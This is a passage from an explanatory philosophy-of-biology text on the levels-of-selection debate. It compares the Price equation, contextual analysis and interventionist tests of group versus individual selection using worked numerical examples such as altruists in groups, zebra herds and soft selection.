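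Sesardic is less convinced that the averaging fallacy explains the whole controversy. Sober and Wilson say that avoiding the fallacy would largely resolve the debate, but they also say that nobody has defended it in its general form. Sesardic replies that some people, including Sterelny and Kitcher, openly defended averaging because they didn't think it was a mistake. If so, calling it a fallacy doesn't answer them, but the example of the efficient gut does, at least if they claim that the averages alone describe the causes.

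Even after translating between the multilevel and individualist vocabularies, biologists can still disagree about whether the groups in a particular species differ enough in their share of altruists for altruism to spread, how much an altruist gives up, and whether the groups mix before selfish individuals take over. These are empirical questions, and the answers don't depend on which vocabulary biologists use. If every group of beavers had the same share of builders, a multilevel theorist could no longer claim that selection between groups favours building, and an individualist could no longer claim that builders have better neighbours.

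Sober and Wilson also accept other perspectives only as different ways of looking at multilevel selection, which is why Boucher doubts that they are pluralists at all. Being able to translate between the perspectives doesn't refute Sober and Wilson's view here either, but the two-group example gives it little support. Someone could agree that altruism reduces each altruist's offspring by one, that living in the second group adds about three, and that altruism would decline if the groups were alike, yet still refuse to call the process group selection. It isn't clear what further fact about the causes they would be denying.

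## Measuring how much each level contributes

One candidate for that further fact is how much each level contributes. If selection between groups and selection within them are both real causes, there ought to be a true answer to how much each contributed when altruists rose from 50% to 51.6% of the population. Biologists have two standard methods for measuring this. The philosopher Okasha (2004) compares them in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis* and finds that they can give different answers even about whether group selection is occurring.

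### Two ways to divide one change

The older method comes from the geneticist George Price. It relies on covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. To calculate it, we subtract the average from each quantity, multiply the two differences for every individual, and average the products. In its simplest form, Price's equation is:

Δz̄ = Cov(z, w)

Here z is an individual's value for some trait, z̄ is the population's average for that trait, and Δz̄ is the change in that average due to selection. Relative fitness, w, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average number. For altruism, z can be 1 for altruists and 0 for selfish individuals, so z̄ is the proportion of altruists in the population.

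If the population consists of groups of equal size, the covariance splits into two terms:

Δz̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E[Cov(z, w)]

Capital letters stand for group averages, so Z is a group's share of altruists and W is its members' average relative fitness. The first term is the covariance of Z and W across groups. For the second term, we calculate the covariance of z and w within each group and then take the average (E) of the results. Price and several biologists after him took the first term to be the effect of group selection and the second to be the effect of individual selection.

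The population in the altruism example averages 12 offspring per head, which gives these values:

| | Group with 20 altruists | Group with 80 altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of altruists (Z) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average relative fitness (W) | 10.8 / 12 = 0.9 | 13.2 / 12 = 1.1 |
| Relative fitness of altruists | 9.96 / 12 = 0.830 | 12.99 / 12 = 1.082 |
| Relative fitness of selfish individuals | 11.01 / 12 = 0.918 | 14.04 / 12 = 1.170 |

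In the group with 20 altruists, Z is 0.3 below its average and W is 0.1 below. In the other group, they are 0.3 and 0.1 above. The product is 0.03 in both groups, so their average, the group term, is +0.030. When a group contains only two types, the covariance within it is the share of one type times the share of the other times the difference in their fitness. Altruists are 0.0875 less fit than their neighbours in both groups, so the individual term is 0.2 × 0.8 × −0.0875, or −0.014. The two terms add up to +0.016, which is the rise from 50% to 51.6%.

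Contextual analysis comes from the social sciences, where researchers might use it to ask whether pupils' results depend on their classmates as well as on their own ability. Heisler and Damuth applied it to selection in 1987. The method treats the group's average as a second trait of each individual and looks for the formula that best predicts fitness from both:

w = a + β₁z + β₂Z + e

The constant a is a starting value, and e is whatever the formula fails to predict. β₁ is the difference that an individual's own trait makes to its fitness when we compare individuals in similar groups. β₂ is the difference that the group's average makes when we compare individuals with the same trait. The change due to selection is then:

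Δz̄ = β₁Var(z) + β₂Var(Z)

Var stands for variance, which is the covariance of a quantity with itself and measures how spread out its values are.

In the example, β₁ is −0.0875, the difference in relative fitness between altruists and selfish individuals in the same group. An altruist's relative fitness is 0.2525 higher in the group with 80 altruists, where Z is 0.6 higher, so β₂ is 0.2525 / 0.6, or 0.421. The same two coefficients fit the selfish individuals, so e is zero. Half the population are altruists, so Var(z) is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each group's Z is 0.3 from the average, so Var(Z) is 0.3², or 0.09. The individual term is therefore −0.0875 × 0.25 = −0.022, and the group term is 0.421 × 0.09 = +0.038. These also add up to +0.016.

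The two methods' results differ by 0.008 because they treat the offspring altruists give up differently. The group with 80 altruists has 60 more of them than the other group, and each gives up about one offspring, so the group's lead in output is smaller than it would be if altruists lost nothing by helping. The Price equation compares the groups' actual outputs, so this loss reduces the group term. Contextual analysis counts every altruist's loss as an individual effect, including the part that reduces the group's lead.

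A smaller oddity of contextual analysis is that each altruist counts as part of its own surroundings, because Z is the average of the whole group. Okasha later described a "neighbour approach" that replaces Z with the average of the *other* members. It fits the biology exactly in this example, because an individual's number of offspring is 10 − z + 5X, where X is the share of altruists among the other 99. The results are +0.037 for groups and −0.021 for individuals, so we now have three correctly calculated figures for the contribution of group selection to the same set of births.

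### A herd that makes no difference

The methods can disagree by much more than 0.008, an error that might not worry a biologist. In a hypothetical population of zebras, each animal's chance of escaping from lions depends only on its own speed. Fast zebras have 12 offspring on average and slow ones have 8, whichever herd they live in. There are two herds of 100, one with 20 fast zebras and the other with 80. Over one generation, the share of fast zebras rises from 50% to 60%.

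The second herd has more offspring because it contains more fast zebras. Its relative fitness is 1.12, compared with 0.88 for the first, so the Price equation gives a group term of 0.3 × 0.12, or +0.036. The individual term is +0.064. More than a third of the change therefore counts as group selection, even though we could predict the outcome without knowing any zebra's herd. In contextual analysis, β₂ is zero and the whole +0.100 is individual selection, which is surely the better answer.

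Sober raised the same problem in 1984, using organisms whose fitness depended on their height. *Independence and the Levels of Selection* (Bourrat 2024) describes a version in which each group contains individuals of only one height. The Price equation then assigns all of the change to groups, which Bourrat calls absurd. He thinks contextual analysis gives the correct answer here, but this seems too generous. If one herd were entirely fast and the other entirely slow, every zebra's own speed would equal its herd's average, and no regression could separate their effects. Someone would have to move a fast zebra into the slow herd and see how it did.

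A supporter of the Price equation can avoid the zebra problem by using Sober and Wilson's definition of a group. Zebras that don't affect one another's fitness through their speed aren't a group with respect to speed, so the group term has nothing to measure. Okasha calls the combination of this definition with the Price equation the modified covariance approach. It works, but a biologist must first find out whether the animals affect one another, which is much of what we wanted to learn from the equation.

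### Equally productive groups

Zebras may well affect one another's chances, though. If lions kill the same number in each herd and always take the slowest, a slow zebra is safer among other slow ones. Biologists call this soft selection. Something outside the groups, often a limited food supply, fixes how much each group produces, and its members compete for shares of that total.

Okasha gives an example with 50 organisms in five groups of ten. Every group produces 20 offspring, but large organisms take more than their share of the food.

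| Large and small members | Large and small offspring |
|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 20 and 0 |
| 8 and 2 | 20 and 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 15 and 5 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 and 10 |
| 1 and 9 | 6 and 14 |

Small organisms fall from 50% to 29% of the population. If z is 1 for small organisms and 0 for large ones, the Price equation gives −0.21 for individuals and 0 for groups, because all groups are equally productive. Contextual analysis gives −0.35 for individuals and +0.14 for groups. The group term is positive because an organism of either size does better when its companions are small. For example, a small organism leaves no offspring in the first group but about 1.6 in the last.

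Whenever groups of equal size have equal output but differ in composition, β₂ equals −β₁. Here they are +1.4 and −1.4. So if contextual analysis detects any individual selection in such a population, it must also detect group selection in the opposite direction.

Many people would reject that conclusion because it conflicts with Lewontin's 1970 principle that selection at a level requires differences in fitness at that level. To them, it seems that selection can't favour some groups over others when every group has 20 offspring. Okasha replies that "group fitness" has two meanings. It can mean the number of *groups* that a group founds, and he accepts the principle in that sense. In models like this one, it means the number of *organisms* that a group produces, and he thinks the principle is then open to question because it is what the two methods disagree about.

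On balance, Okasha prefers contextual analysis. To learn whether a group's character affects fitness, we have to control for individual traits correlated with it, just as we would control for speed before concluding that a pale tail helps a deer. He also argues that anyone who defines groups by their effects on members' fitness, as Sober and Wilson do, should care most about whether such effects exist. Sober and Wilson nevertheless told him that soft selection involves no group selection, although a footnote in *Unto Others* describes contextual analysis as the better method. Okasha admits that neither side can win outright, because each can stipulate what it means by "group selection".

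The three examples give quite different pictures of the two methods:

| Case | Total change | Price: groups | Price: individuals | Contextual: groups | Contextual: individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | +0.016 | +0.030 | −0.014 | +0.038 | −0.022 |
| Zebras | +0.100 | +0.036 | +0.064 | 0 | +0.100 |
| Soft selection | −0.210 | 0 | −0.210 | +0.140 | −0.350 |

### The same methods applied to genes

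We can also use these methods one level down, by treating a genotype as a group with two members, its alleles. Okasha calls this kind of move frameshifting. In the deer herd example from the start of the debate, it lets us ask how much of the change was due to genotypes and how much to alleles.

The fast allele, F, rose from 50% to 58.3% of the copies. The Price equation assigns this whole increase of 8.3 percentage points to genotypes, because two alleles in the same deer survive or die together, so there is no selection inside a deer. Contextual analysis gives the same answer. The neighbour approach instead assigns the whole increase to alleles, because replacing an S with an F adds 20 percentage points to the chance of survival whatever the other copy is, and F and S have the same mix of neighbours in this herd. The methods therefore disagree even in this very simple example of selection.

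Contextual analysis runs into trouble when an organism passes on its two alleles unequally. In an example from Okasha, organisms with two copies of an allele A contribute 16 allele copies to the next generation, those with one A and one B contribute 12, and those with two copies of B contribute 8. The mixed organisms pass on 8 copies of A and 4 of B, so each A leaves 8 copies and each B leaves 4, whatever it is paired with. Contextual analysis therefore treats this as selection on alleles alone.

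This is hard to accept, because the genotypes do differ in how much they reproduce. The figures of 8 and 4 are constant only because the organisms' reproductive success happens to match the unfair transmission of A, though the two are unrelated. If the genotypes occur in the ratio 1:2:1, the Price equation assigns half the change to each level, which is at least a more natural description of the two processes.

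Okasha concludes that the analogy between genotypes and groups is limited. The organisms in a group have fitnesses of their own, and the group's fitness depends on them, whereas he thinks an allele has a fitness only because the organism carrying it does. Waters would presumably object to that description of alleles. But Okasha also thinks that biologists may need different methods at different levels, and in his 2006 book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* he concludes that no causal division between levels is fully general. Contextual analysis is usually better for groups and the Price equation for genes within organisms.

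### Which questions have factual answers

Sober separates three questions: whether selection acts at a level at all, which of two levels has stronger selection, and how much each level contributes. Someone can be a realist about whether selection acts at a level and a conventionalist about how much that level contributes.

This can also happen outside biology. Suppose a bakery used to sell 100 loaves a day at £2 and now sells 120 at £3, raising its daily income from £200 to £360. The higher price alone would have added £100, and the extra sales alone would have added £40. The other £20 comes from charging the extra £1 for each of the 20 extra loaves. An accountant can attribute that £20 to price or to sales, or split it, and no further study of the bakery will show which is right. It is still a fact that both changes raised income, and that the price rise contributed more however the accountant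 divides the £20.

The disputed 0.008 in the altruism example reflects the uneven distribution of altruists rather than two changes multiplying each other, but it has a similar status. Altruists' losses reduce one group's output more than the other's, and we can record this as a fact about individuals or about groups.

In soft selection, one method finds group selection and the other doesn't, but both sides accept that no group outproduces another and that organisms do better with small companions. The question "Is group selection active?" could be about either differences in group output or the effect of companions. Which of these to call group selection is a matter of convention, but whether each is present in a real population has a definite answer that could be discovered.

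Which level is stronger is sometimes a factual question and sometimes not. If two levels push a trait in opposite directions, the direction of the total change shows which is stronger. On all three methods, selection between groups favours altruism and selection within them opposes it. Altruism spread, so the group level must be stronger on all three. When both levels push the same way, the direction of the total doesn't show which is stronger. If the zebra herds had 10 and 90 fast members, the Price equation would give +0.064 for herds and +0.036 for individuals, so the herd level would be stronger, but contextual analysis would still give zero for herds.

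This limits what a monist can demand. A single correct account of altruism can include the fitness each altruist loses, the fitness its companions gain and how the groups differ. It can include a single correct percentage for group selection only after someone defines "contribution". This also gives the pluralist only limited support. The figure +0.030 correctly describes how group output varies with the share of altruists, and +0.038 correctly describes the effect of companions. Because these figures measure different things, accepting both doesn't yet require two correct accounts of the same cause.

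### Whether levels can push against each other

Sober and Wilson compared selection at two levels to two people pushing a billiard ball. Bourrat thinks this kind of comparison goes wrong before any measuring begins. Someone can push a ball rolling downhill without changing the gravity or friction on it, but all three forces act on the ball as a whole. He argues that a proper analogy for levels would compare the friction on the ball with the total friction on its atoms, which no physicist would expect to vary independently.

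The reason is supervenience, which means that a whole cannot change unless its parts or their arrangement change. If a group consists only of its members, we can't change how well the group does without changing something about the members. Okasha had answered in his book that this only makes selection on groups depend on *some* facts about their members, not necessarily on their fitness. An animal's fitness, for instance, doesn't seem to depend on how many cells it has.

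Bourrat replies that fitness means long-run success. A cancer cell can outreproduce its neighbours for a while, but if bodies have a maximum size, a type of cell can spread indefinitely only by getting into more and more bodies. In the long run, the success of the cells and that of the bodies go together. He allows an exception for wholes with no size limit, such as species.

He then asks whether the standard methods satisfy a weaker kind of independence, in which we can change the strength of selection at one level without changing it at the other, while wholes still depend on their parts. His example has two groups of two organisms. The trait values are 1 and 2 in one group and 2 and 3 in the other, and each organism has as many offspring as its trait value. If strength is the rise in relative fitness for each extra unit of the trait, the Price equation gives selection a strength of 0.5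 both within each group and between the groups.

Bourrat lowers one organism's trait in the second group from 2 to 1 while keeping its number of offspring the same. The strength of selection within that group falls to 0.25, as intended, but the group's average trait also falls, so the strength of selection between groups rises to 1. Contextual analysis has the same problem. In a similar example where the individual and group strengths both begin at 0.25, the same change lowers the individual strength to 0.15 and raises the group strength to 0.85. Bourrat concludes that the neighbour approach also fails the test, and he proposes his own division, based on functional units, that is meant to pass it.

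His argument is convincing against the picture of separate forces, but less so as a reason to think that the standard methods measure nothing real, because a test that changes one individual at a time is very strict. Changing one person's income in a village usually changes both the average income and the gap between rich and poor. We have to change at least two incomes to alter the gap without altering the average, yet the two are different facts about the village.

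In the altruism example, too, one level can change without the other. If every altruist also gave some food to its selfish neighbours, and the food was equally useful to both, the gap in offspring between selfish individuals and altruists would widen within each group, but the groups would still produce 1,080 and 1,320 offspring. Only the individual term of the Price equation would change. Bourrat anticipates this reply and calls such compensating changes a "very partial win", since most changes affect both levels. That is fair if we want to be able to change each level independently. A realist can give up that independence and still claim that differences between groups and differences within them are both real.

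### Selection as a statistical summary

A more radical response is that biologists cannot divide selection's causal contribution among levels because selection isn't a cause. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew defended this view of selection in 2002, and Walsh (2004) applied it to the levels debate in *Bookkeeping or metaphysics*. He argues that the theory of natural selection is itself a sophisticated kind of bookkeeping, which explains changes in a population by citing the population's statistical structure. If that is all the theory does, there is no substantive question about the units of selection.

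In *Four Pillars of Statisticalism*, Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017) compare natural selection to the spread of a drop of purple dye in water. The dye molecules move at random, and no "diffusive force" pushes them. At first there are more of them on one side of an imaginary barrier, so more cross from that side than from the other, and the dye spreads until the water is evenly pink. Likewise, organisms are born, reproduce and die for all sorts of reasons, and the frequency of a trait changes as a result. On this view, selection is not an additional cause acting on the population.

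They accept that birds eat moths and that such events affect a population. But they distinguish the causal struggle for existence that Darwin described from the mathematical models that biologists developed in the 20th century, which use the growth rates of abstract types. These models apply equally well to competing investment portfolios, which do not undergo biological selection.

Walsh and his co-authors also argue that selection in the mathematical sense depends on the model. In their example, a population starts with 10 each of two types of asexual organism, H and T. In warm years an H has 6 offspring and a T has 4, and in cool years the numbers are reversed. After six warm years and two cool ones, there are about five H for every T. A model that includes temperature shows selection for H in most years. A model that uses only the average number of offspring, 5 for both types, shows no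 difference in fitness, so the rise of H counts as drift. They conclude that there is no fact, independent of the choice of model, about whether H rose by selection or drift.

A causal realist can accept the example and resist the conclusion. Warm weather helped H to reproduce, whichever model a biologist uses. The model with only averages leaves this out, just as the allele averages for sickle-cell anaemia at equilibrium leave out the children who die. "Drift" in such a model partly means "change due to something the model leaves out", so it isn't surprising that what counts as drift depends on the model.

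The realist can also answer the dye example. Walsh and colleagues accept that a large-scale property can be a cause, since air pressure can burst a balloon even though pressure is only the combined effect of many molecules. They think selection is different because individual births and deaths logically entail the change in the population, whereas the motions of molecules only cause the balloon to burst. This is true of past births and deaths, since we can calculate the new frequency of S if we know which children survived malaria. But resistance to malaria makes a child's survival more likely without entailing it, and genotypes differ in resistance before anyone dies. If "selection" refers to such differences, it isn't just another name for the change in frequency.

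Defenders of the statistical view can partly answer this by pointing out that a trait's growth rate isn't simply the average of its bearers' chances of surviving and reproducing. It can also depend on population size and the age at which organisms breed. This is a good reason not to equate the growth rate with that average, but the rate can depend on resistance to malaria as well.

In 2007, Sober and Lawrence Shapiro accused the statisticalists of mistakenly arguing, without looking at the evidence, that selection has no effects. Ariew and Rice (2015), in *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Natural Selection*, reply that the statisticalists' view of explanation doesn't require them to argue this. They compare it to Francis Galton's statistical explanation of why very tall parents tend to have children closer to the average height, which can succeed without listing what made each child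 tall or short. This makes the statisticalists' position more plausible. It also makes it less threatening to a realist, because an explanation can leave out causes that exist.

If the statistical view of the models is right, neither the gene-level nor the genotype-level model of sickle-cell selection describes causes, which undermines Waters's position as well as the monists'. Wimsatt's complaint about genetic bookkeeping would apply equally to every level. Figures such as +0.030 and +0.038 would be different summaries of the same births, and it would be a mistake to ask which is the true causal share.

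But much of the original dispute was about what happens to individual organisms, not about those figures. Statisticalists agree that individual organisms live and die for reasons, so they still need to know whether a selfish neighbour benefits from an altruist's help, or whether one allele in a male mouse disables the sperm that carry the other. They also have to say whether a child is protected from malaria by its genotype or by an S allele paired with an A allele. Denying that selection is a force on populations doesn't answer that last question, which is about why a single child survives.

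## What interventions can and cannot settle

An experiment seems able to settle whether a child survives malaria because of its AS genotype or because it carries an S allele paired with an A. Researchers usually look for causes by changing one thing and watching what happens to another. James Woodward built his theory of causation on this practice, and Waters relied on it when he argued that models at different levels can describe the same causes.

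In its simplest form, the theory holds that X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X that affects Y only through X. Suppose a biologist paints pale moths black to find out whether colour affects survival, and the paint turns out to be poisonous. More of the painted moths die because the paint poisons them, so painting them was not an intervention on colour.

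Earlier philosophers also connected causes with manipulation, but they relied on the idea of a free human action. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that this idea is unsuitable for the role. Woodward's interventions don't have to be human actions, and they don't have to actually occur. His account depends on what would happen if they did.

The sickle-cell allele didn't count as a cause of survival under the same-direction requirement, but it does under this definition because of the words "in at least some circumstances". Replacing an A with an S would change a child's chances of survival whichever the other allele was, and the definition doesn't require the change to be in the same direction each time.

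### Resizing the balls

Waters applies the theory to Sober's toy. Resizing the balls changes which ones get through, but repainting them doesn't, so a model that explains the result by colour is false, however well it predicts.

Waters then compares two models that both pass. One explains the result by the balls' circumference and the other by their diameter. Shrinking a ball from 3 cm across to 1 cm reduces its circumference from about 9.4 cm to 3.1 cm and lets it fit through a 2 cm hole. No one can change a ball's circumference without changing its diameter, or the reverse. He concludes that it makes no sense to ask which is the real cause.

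This seems right, although it takes some care to reconcile with the definition of an intervention. An intervention on diameter is supposed to affect the outcome only through diameter, but every change in diameter also changes the circumference. If we treated the two as separate variables, we would have to conclude, absurdly, that neither is a cause, when in fact both measure the size of the ball.

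### From balls to groups

Waters claims that any intervention that changes genotype-level fitnesses also changes gene-level fitnesses. Changing the survival of AS children, for instance, also changes the fitnesses of S beside A and of A beside S. He extends the point to groups and concludes that it makes no sense to say there is selection for a property of groups but not for any property of individuals.

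The extension relies on supervenience, which runs in only one direction. A group's share of altruists can't change unless some members change or move, but members can change while the share stays the same. Suppose that in the group with 80 altruists, one altruist turns selfish and one selfish member turns altruistic. The group still has 80 altruists and 1,320 offspring. Group and individual are therefore only partly like circumference and diameter, which each fix the other.

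A group can also change when none of the organisms do, if some of its members swap places with members of another group. So the argument depends on what counts as a property of an individual. If only an organism's own traits count, such as being an altruist, group properties can vary while individual properties stay the same, and Waters's conclusion doesn't follow. If the traits of its companions count too, the comparison works. An altruist with 79 altruists among its 99 companions must be in a group of 100 with 80 altruists, and vice versa.

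The sickle-cell case has the same structure. Having an S doesn't fix a child's genotype, but having an S beside an A does.

### Regrouping the altruists

The altruism example can be tested by an experimenter who moves 30 altruists from the group with 80 to the group with 20, and 30 selfish organisms the other way, without changing any organism's own trait.

| | Groups with 20 and 80 altruists | Groups with 50 each |
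|---|---|---|
| Altruists among an altruist's 99 companions, on average | 67 | 49 |
| Altruists among a selfish individual's 99 companions, on average | 32 | 50 |
| Altruists in the next generation | 51.6% | 47.8% |

Altruists now become rarer instead of spreading, so by Woodward's test the grouping is a cause of the change in altruism. The same experiment on the two zebra herds would make no difference, because a zebra's herd doesn't affect how many offspring it has. So the intervention distinguishes the altruist case from the zebra case, which the Price equation does not.

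Making the groups alike doesn't settle whether to call the process group selection. A multilevel theorist can say that it removed selection between groups and left only selection within them, which works against altruism. An individualist can say that the average altruist lost 18 altruistic companions and the average selfish organism gained 18. Both statements are true. Trying more groupings won't help us choose between them, because the composition of the groups determines how many altruistic companions each type has.

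An experimenter can separate belonging to a group from receiving its help. If the groups keep their 20 and 80 altruists, but each altruist's help spreads evenly over the other 199 organisms, altruists average 11.49 offspring and selfish individuals 12.51, so altruists fall to 47.9% of the population. Grouping matters only because it determines who gets the help. Sober and Wilson could easily accept this, since by their definition the two sets would no longer be separate groups.

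### Altruism without separate groups

If moving organisms around were enough to demonstrate group selection, it would demonstrate group selection even in populations with no separate groups. Imagine 200 plants growing in a ring, half of them altruists. Each altruist has one fewer offspring than the usual 10 but enables each of its two neighbours to have 2.5 more.

If the altruists all grow in one unbroken stretch, nearly all of them have two altruistic neighbours and 14 offspring each, and altruists make up 58.1% of the next generation. If altruists and selfish plants alternate, every altruist has 9 offspring and every selfish plant has 15, and altruists fall to 37.5%.

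In *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, Godfrey-Smith (2006) argues that populations structured purely by neighbours can evolve altruism but are not properly described in multilevel terms. In the ring, for example, each plant affects its neighbours, which affect theirs, so by Sober and Wilson's definition the whole ring is a single group, with no other group to compete with. If we instead call every plant and its two neighbours a group, each plant belongs to three groups at once, and it is hard to say which group its offspring should count towards.

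Experiments could detect a further difference between the two-group example and the ring. In the two-group example, whichever 80 members of a group are altruists, the group will have 1,320 offspring, 78.7% of them altruists. In the ring, altruists make up 50% of the members in both arrangements, but their share of the next generation is 37.5% in one and 58.1% in the other. Making half of the ring altruistic therefore has no definite effect until someone specifies where the altruists are.

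This gives a multilevel theorist a factual reason to treat the two groups, but not the ring, as units. The individualist's description is still true in both cases.

### Whether to hold the parts fixed

One objection to the regrouping experiment is that it didn't test the groups, because it also changed each organism's companions. On this view, a fair test would change only the group and keep every organism and its companions the same.

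No such test is possible, and Lawrence Shapiro and Sober argued in 2007 that nobody should ask for one. They were writing mainly about the mind. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had argued that if a physical state of the brain is enough to make someone's arm go up, a mental state that supervenes on it contributes nothing further to causing the movement. Shapiro and Sober compared the test this argument seems to call for with an experiment by the 19th-century biologist August Weismann, who cut off the tails of mice for several generations and found that their young still had normal tails. Weismann could change a parent's tail without changing what it passed on through its sperm or eggs, so his experiment could show that the tail itself had no effect on the next generation. No one can change a mental state while keeping everything it supervenes on the same, so the failure to find an effect under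 those conditions isn't evidence of anything.

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), Woodward argues that the standard arguments against higher-level causes rest on mistakes about what to hold fixed. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), he rejects the demand that an intervention on a higher-level variable leave its lower-level basis unchanged. An intervention on a whole also changes its parts or their arrangement, so this demand would rule out every higher-level cause.

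Baltimore (2010) disputes this in *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober's Empirical Approach*, which defends a principle that Kim's argument relies on. Roughly, a supervening property with no causal powers beyond those of its basis isn't a cause unless it is identical with that basis. If a gene-level monist used this principle against groups and genotypes, it would also threaten alleles, since alleles supervene on molecules and molecules on atoms. A monist who replied that an allele is just a certain arrangement of molecules would have to explain why a group isn't just an arrangement of organisms.

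Shapiro and Sober's position helps a multilevel theorist defend groups as causes, but it doesn't help anyone show that groups are the *only* causes. If we let the individuals' surroundings change along with the groups, the experiment supports both the claim that the groups made a difference and the claim that the surroundings did, but if we forbid this, it supports neither.

### Proportional causes

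Another way to choose between levels is to require, following the philosopher Stephen Yablo, that a cause be proportional to its effect. A proportional cause includes enough detail to account for the effect and no more. If a ball 1.37 cm across falls through a 2 cm hole, its being under 2 cm across is a more proportional cause than its being exactly 1.37 cm across, because a 1.5 cm ball would also have fallen through.

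In the altruism example, which level gives the better explanation depends on the effect being explained. The second group has 1,320 offspring whichever 80 of its members are altruists, so listing them adds needless detail, and the group-level cause is the better explanation. But the group's composition isn't enough to explain why one particular member had 12.99 offspring, since its selfish neighbours had 14.04. To explain that, we need the organism's own trait as well as the composition of its group.

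Proportionality helps even less in the sickle-cell case. "The child has an S" contains too little detail to explain survival, since SS children have one too. "The child is AS" and "the child has an S beside an A" are equally detailed, so proportionality doesn't favor either of Waters's two models.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that even with a proportionality requirement added, Woodward's account favours explanations at too low a level or at one so high that they are almost empty. Suppose we describe the balls in the toy example with a variable that has only two values, 1 cm and 3 cm. Every change in this variable changes the outcome, so it looks perfectly proportional even though it is far too specific. If we instead require the values to cover every possible ball, the best fit may be a variable with the values "has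 whatever it takes to get through the hole" and "lacks it", which explains nothing.

*Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* criticizes two replies to arguments like Kim's because both require causes to be proportional. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, used measures from information theory and found that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes can be autonomous. They consider specificity much more informative. Specificity is roughly how finely the values of a cause control the values of its effect, as a volume dial controls a radio more finely than an on-off switch.

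Specificity doesn't settle the matter for altruism either. Each extra altruist adds exactly four offspring to its group's total, so the group's composition finely controls its output. But who an organism is grouped with controls that organism's number of offspring just as finely. And even if one description were more proportional or more specific, the other could still be true, as it is true that the ball in the toy fell through because it was 1.37 cm across.

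### Parameters that can change separately

Waters and Kerr suggested a more practical criterion, which is to prefer a model whose parameters we can change one at a time. It works well for the t-allele in mice. Suppose, as before, that half of the males with one t survive and 90% of their sperm carry it, which gives t a fitness of 0.9 and the normal allele 0.1. A treatment that protected the normal sperm would change only the share of sperm carrying t, but both fitnesses would change to 0.5. A treatment that raised survival to 75% would change only survival, but the fitnesses would change to 1.35 and 0.15. This is a good reason to model these mice with survival and sperm share, and it strengthens Lloyd and colleagues' complaint that the gene-level numbers mix the two.

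Altruism gives a less tidy result. The table shows how three different changes would affect Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's parameters in the group with 80 altruists.

| Change | Offspring per altruist (α) | Offspring per selfish individual (β) | Group output (π) | Altruists' share of output (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.99 | 14.04 | 1,320 | 78.7% |
| Each altruist gets extra food worth one offspring | 13.99 | 14.04 | 1,400 | 79.9% |
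| A better site gives every member 50% more offspring | 19.48 | 21.06 | 1,980 | 78.7% |
| Each altruist gives food worth half an offspring to selfish members | 12.49 | 16.04 | 1,320 | 75.7% |

Extra food for altruists changes only one of the individual-level parameters, α, but both of the group-level ones, the group's output and the altruists' share of it. The better site changes only the group's output and the transfer of food changes only the altruists' share, but each changes both individual-level parameters. Which parameters change together is a fact about each intervention, but the criterion can't select one model for all three.

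Robert Wilson objects that these parameters are too individualistic to capture what groups do, because they count the organisms a group produces and ignore how those organisms form new groups. The altruism example partly supports his objection. After one generation, 51.6% of the population are altruists. If they spread evenly across new groups of 100, their share will fall to about 49.4% in the next generation, but if the new groups are uneven enough, it will rise again. So a change in how groups form can change the course of evolution without changing the four numbers for any kind of group. But his objection concerns those four numbers, and Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's full models also include how many groups of each kind there are.

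Bourrat also wants levels of selection to be separately changeable, and he designed his own way of dividing them to allow this. He would measure each organism's trait when it is alone and attribute to the group level any difference that being in a group makes. Woodlice, for example, resist drying out better when they cluster together. A woodlouse's resistance on its own would belong to the individual level, and the extra resistance it gains in a cluster would belong to the group level.

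In his example with two groups of two organisms, lowering one organism's solitary trait value from 1 to 0 halves the strength of individual selection, from 0.6 to 0.3, and leaves the strength of group selection at 1. His division therefore passes the test that the Price equation and contextual analysis failed. It fails the test if he divides the number of offspring instead of the trait. When one organism has an extra offspring that it would also have had alone, the strength of individual selection rises from 0.375 to 0.556, but the strength of group selection also changes, from 0.125 to 0.111. Group selection changes only because the calculation uses relative fitness. The extra birth raises the population's average fitness, which lowers everyone else's relative fitness, but the number of offspring due to company stays the same.

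Bourrat takes his results as support for dividing traits and not offspring. Altruism makes this hard to accept. If an altruist is just as altruistic alone as in a group, dividing the trait credits the whole rise of 0.016 to individuals. It would also credit them with the whole fall after the experimenter regroups them, although no individual's trait has changed. Dividing offspring fails the test but gives a better account of this case. If altruists have 9 offspring alone and selfish individuals have 10, the individual level contributes −0.021 and the group level +0.037, as in the neighbour approach.

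Bourrat notes that his test, though inspired by Woodward, doesn't straightforwardly test whether selection at one level causes selection at another, because changing a member necessarily changes the group. He also requires only that separate changes be logically possible, which leaves open whether a biologist could make them. He says that the woodlice case would need experiments.

### Entwined levels

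Robert Wilson thinks biological levels are often too closely connected to be separated. He calls such levels entwined, meaning they reliably occur together and make no distinct contributions to fitness.

Wilson describes an imaginary species that lives in nests. Large individuals keep out invaders by blocking holes with their bodies, and the best-defended nests have a certain proportion of large members. Too many would use up the food. But individuals can grow large only in well-defended nests, where the division of labour leaves more members free to forage. Selection within nests favours large bodies until they reach the right proportion, and selection between nests favours that same proportion. Wilson compares the two processes to winds that merge into a gale. He argues that we can separate them only in thought or by experiments that alter the relationships we wanted to study.

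Wilson's real example is Michael Wade's work on flour beetles. Wade selected groups with high rates of population growth and compared them with randomly chosen groups and with groups in which only individuals competed. Under some conditions, selection on groups had a much stronger effect. But a group's growth rate depends on how often its members eat one another, so an experimenter who picks the fastest-growing groups also picks less cannibalistic beetles. Wilson therefore doubts that such experiments isolate a property of groups.

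Wilson's argument is more convincing against the idea that each level must have its own measurable share of the result than as a limit on what experiments can reveal. A researcher could plug the holes in a poorly defended nest with wax. If the nest then did well without any large members, we would know that keeping invaders out matters, and that large bodies help at least partly by keeping them out. The wax changes the relationship between body size and defence, but resizing a ball in Sober's toy also changes the relationship between size and colour, and that is how we learn that colour has no effect.

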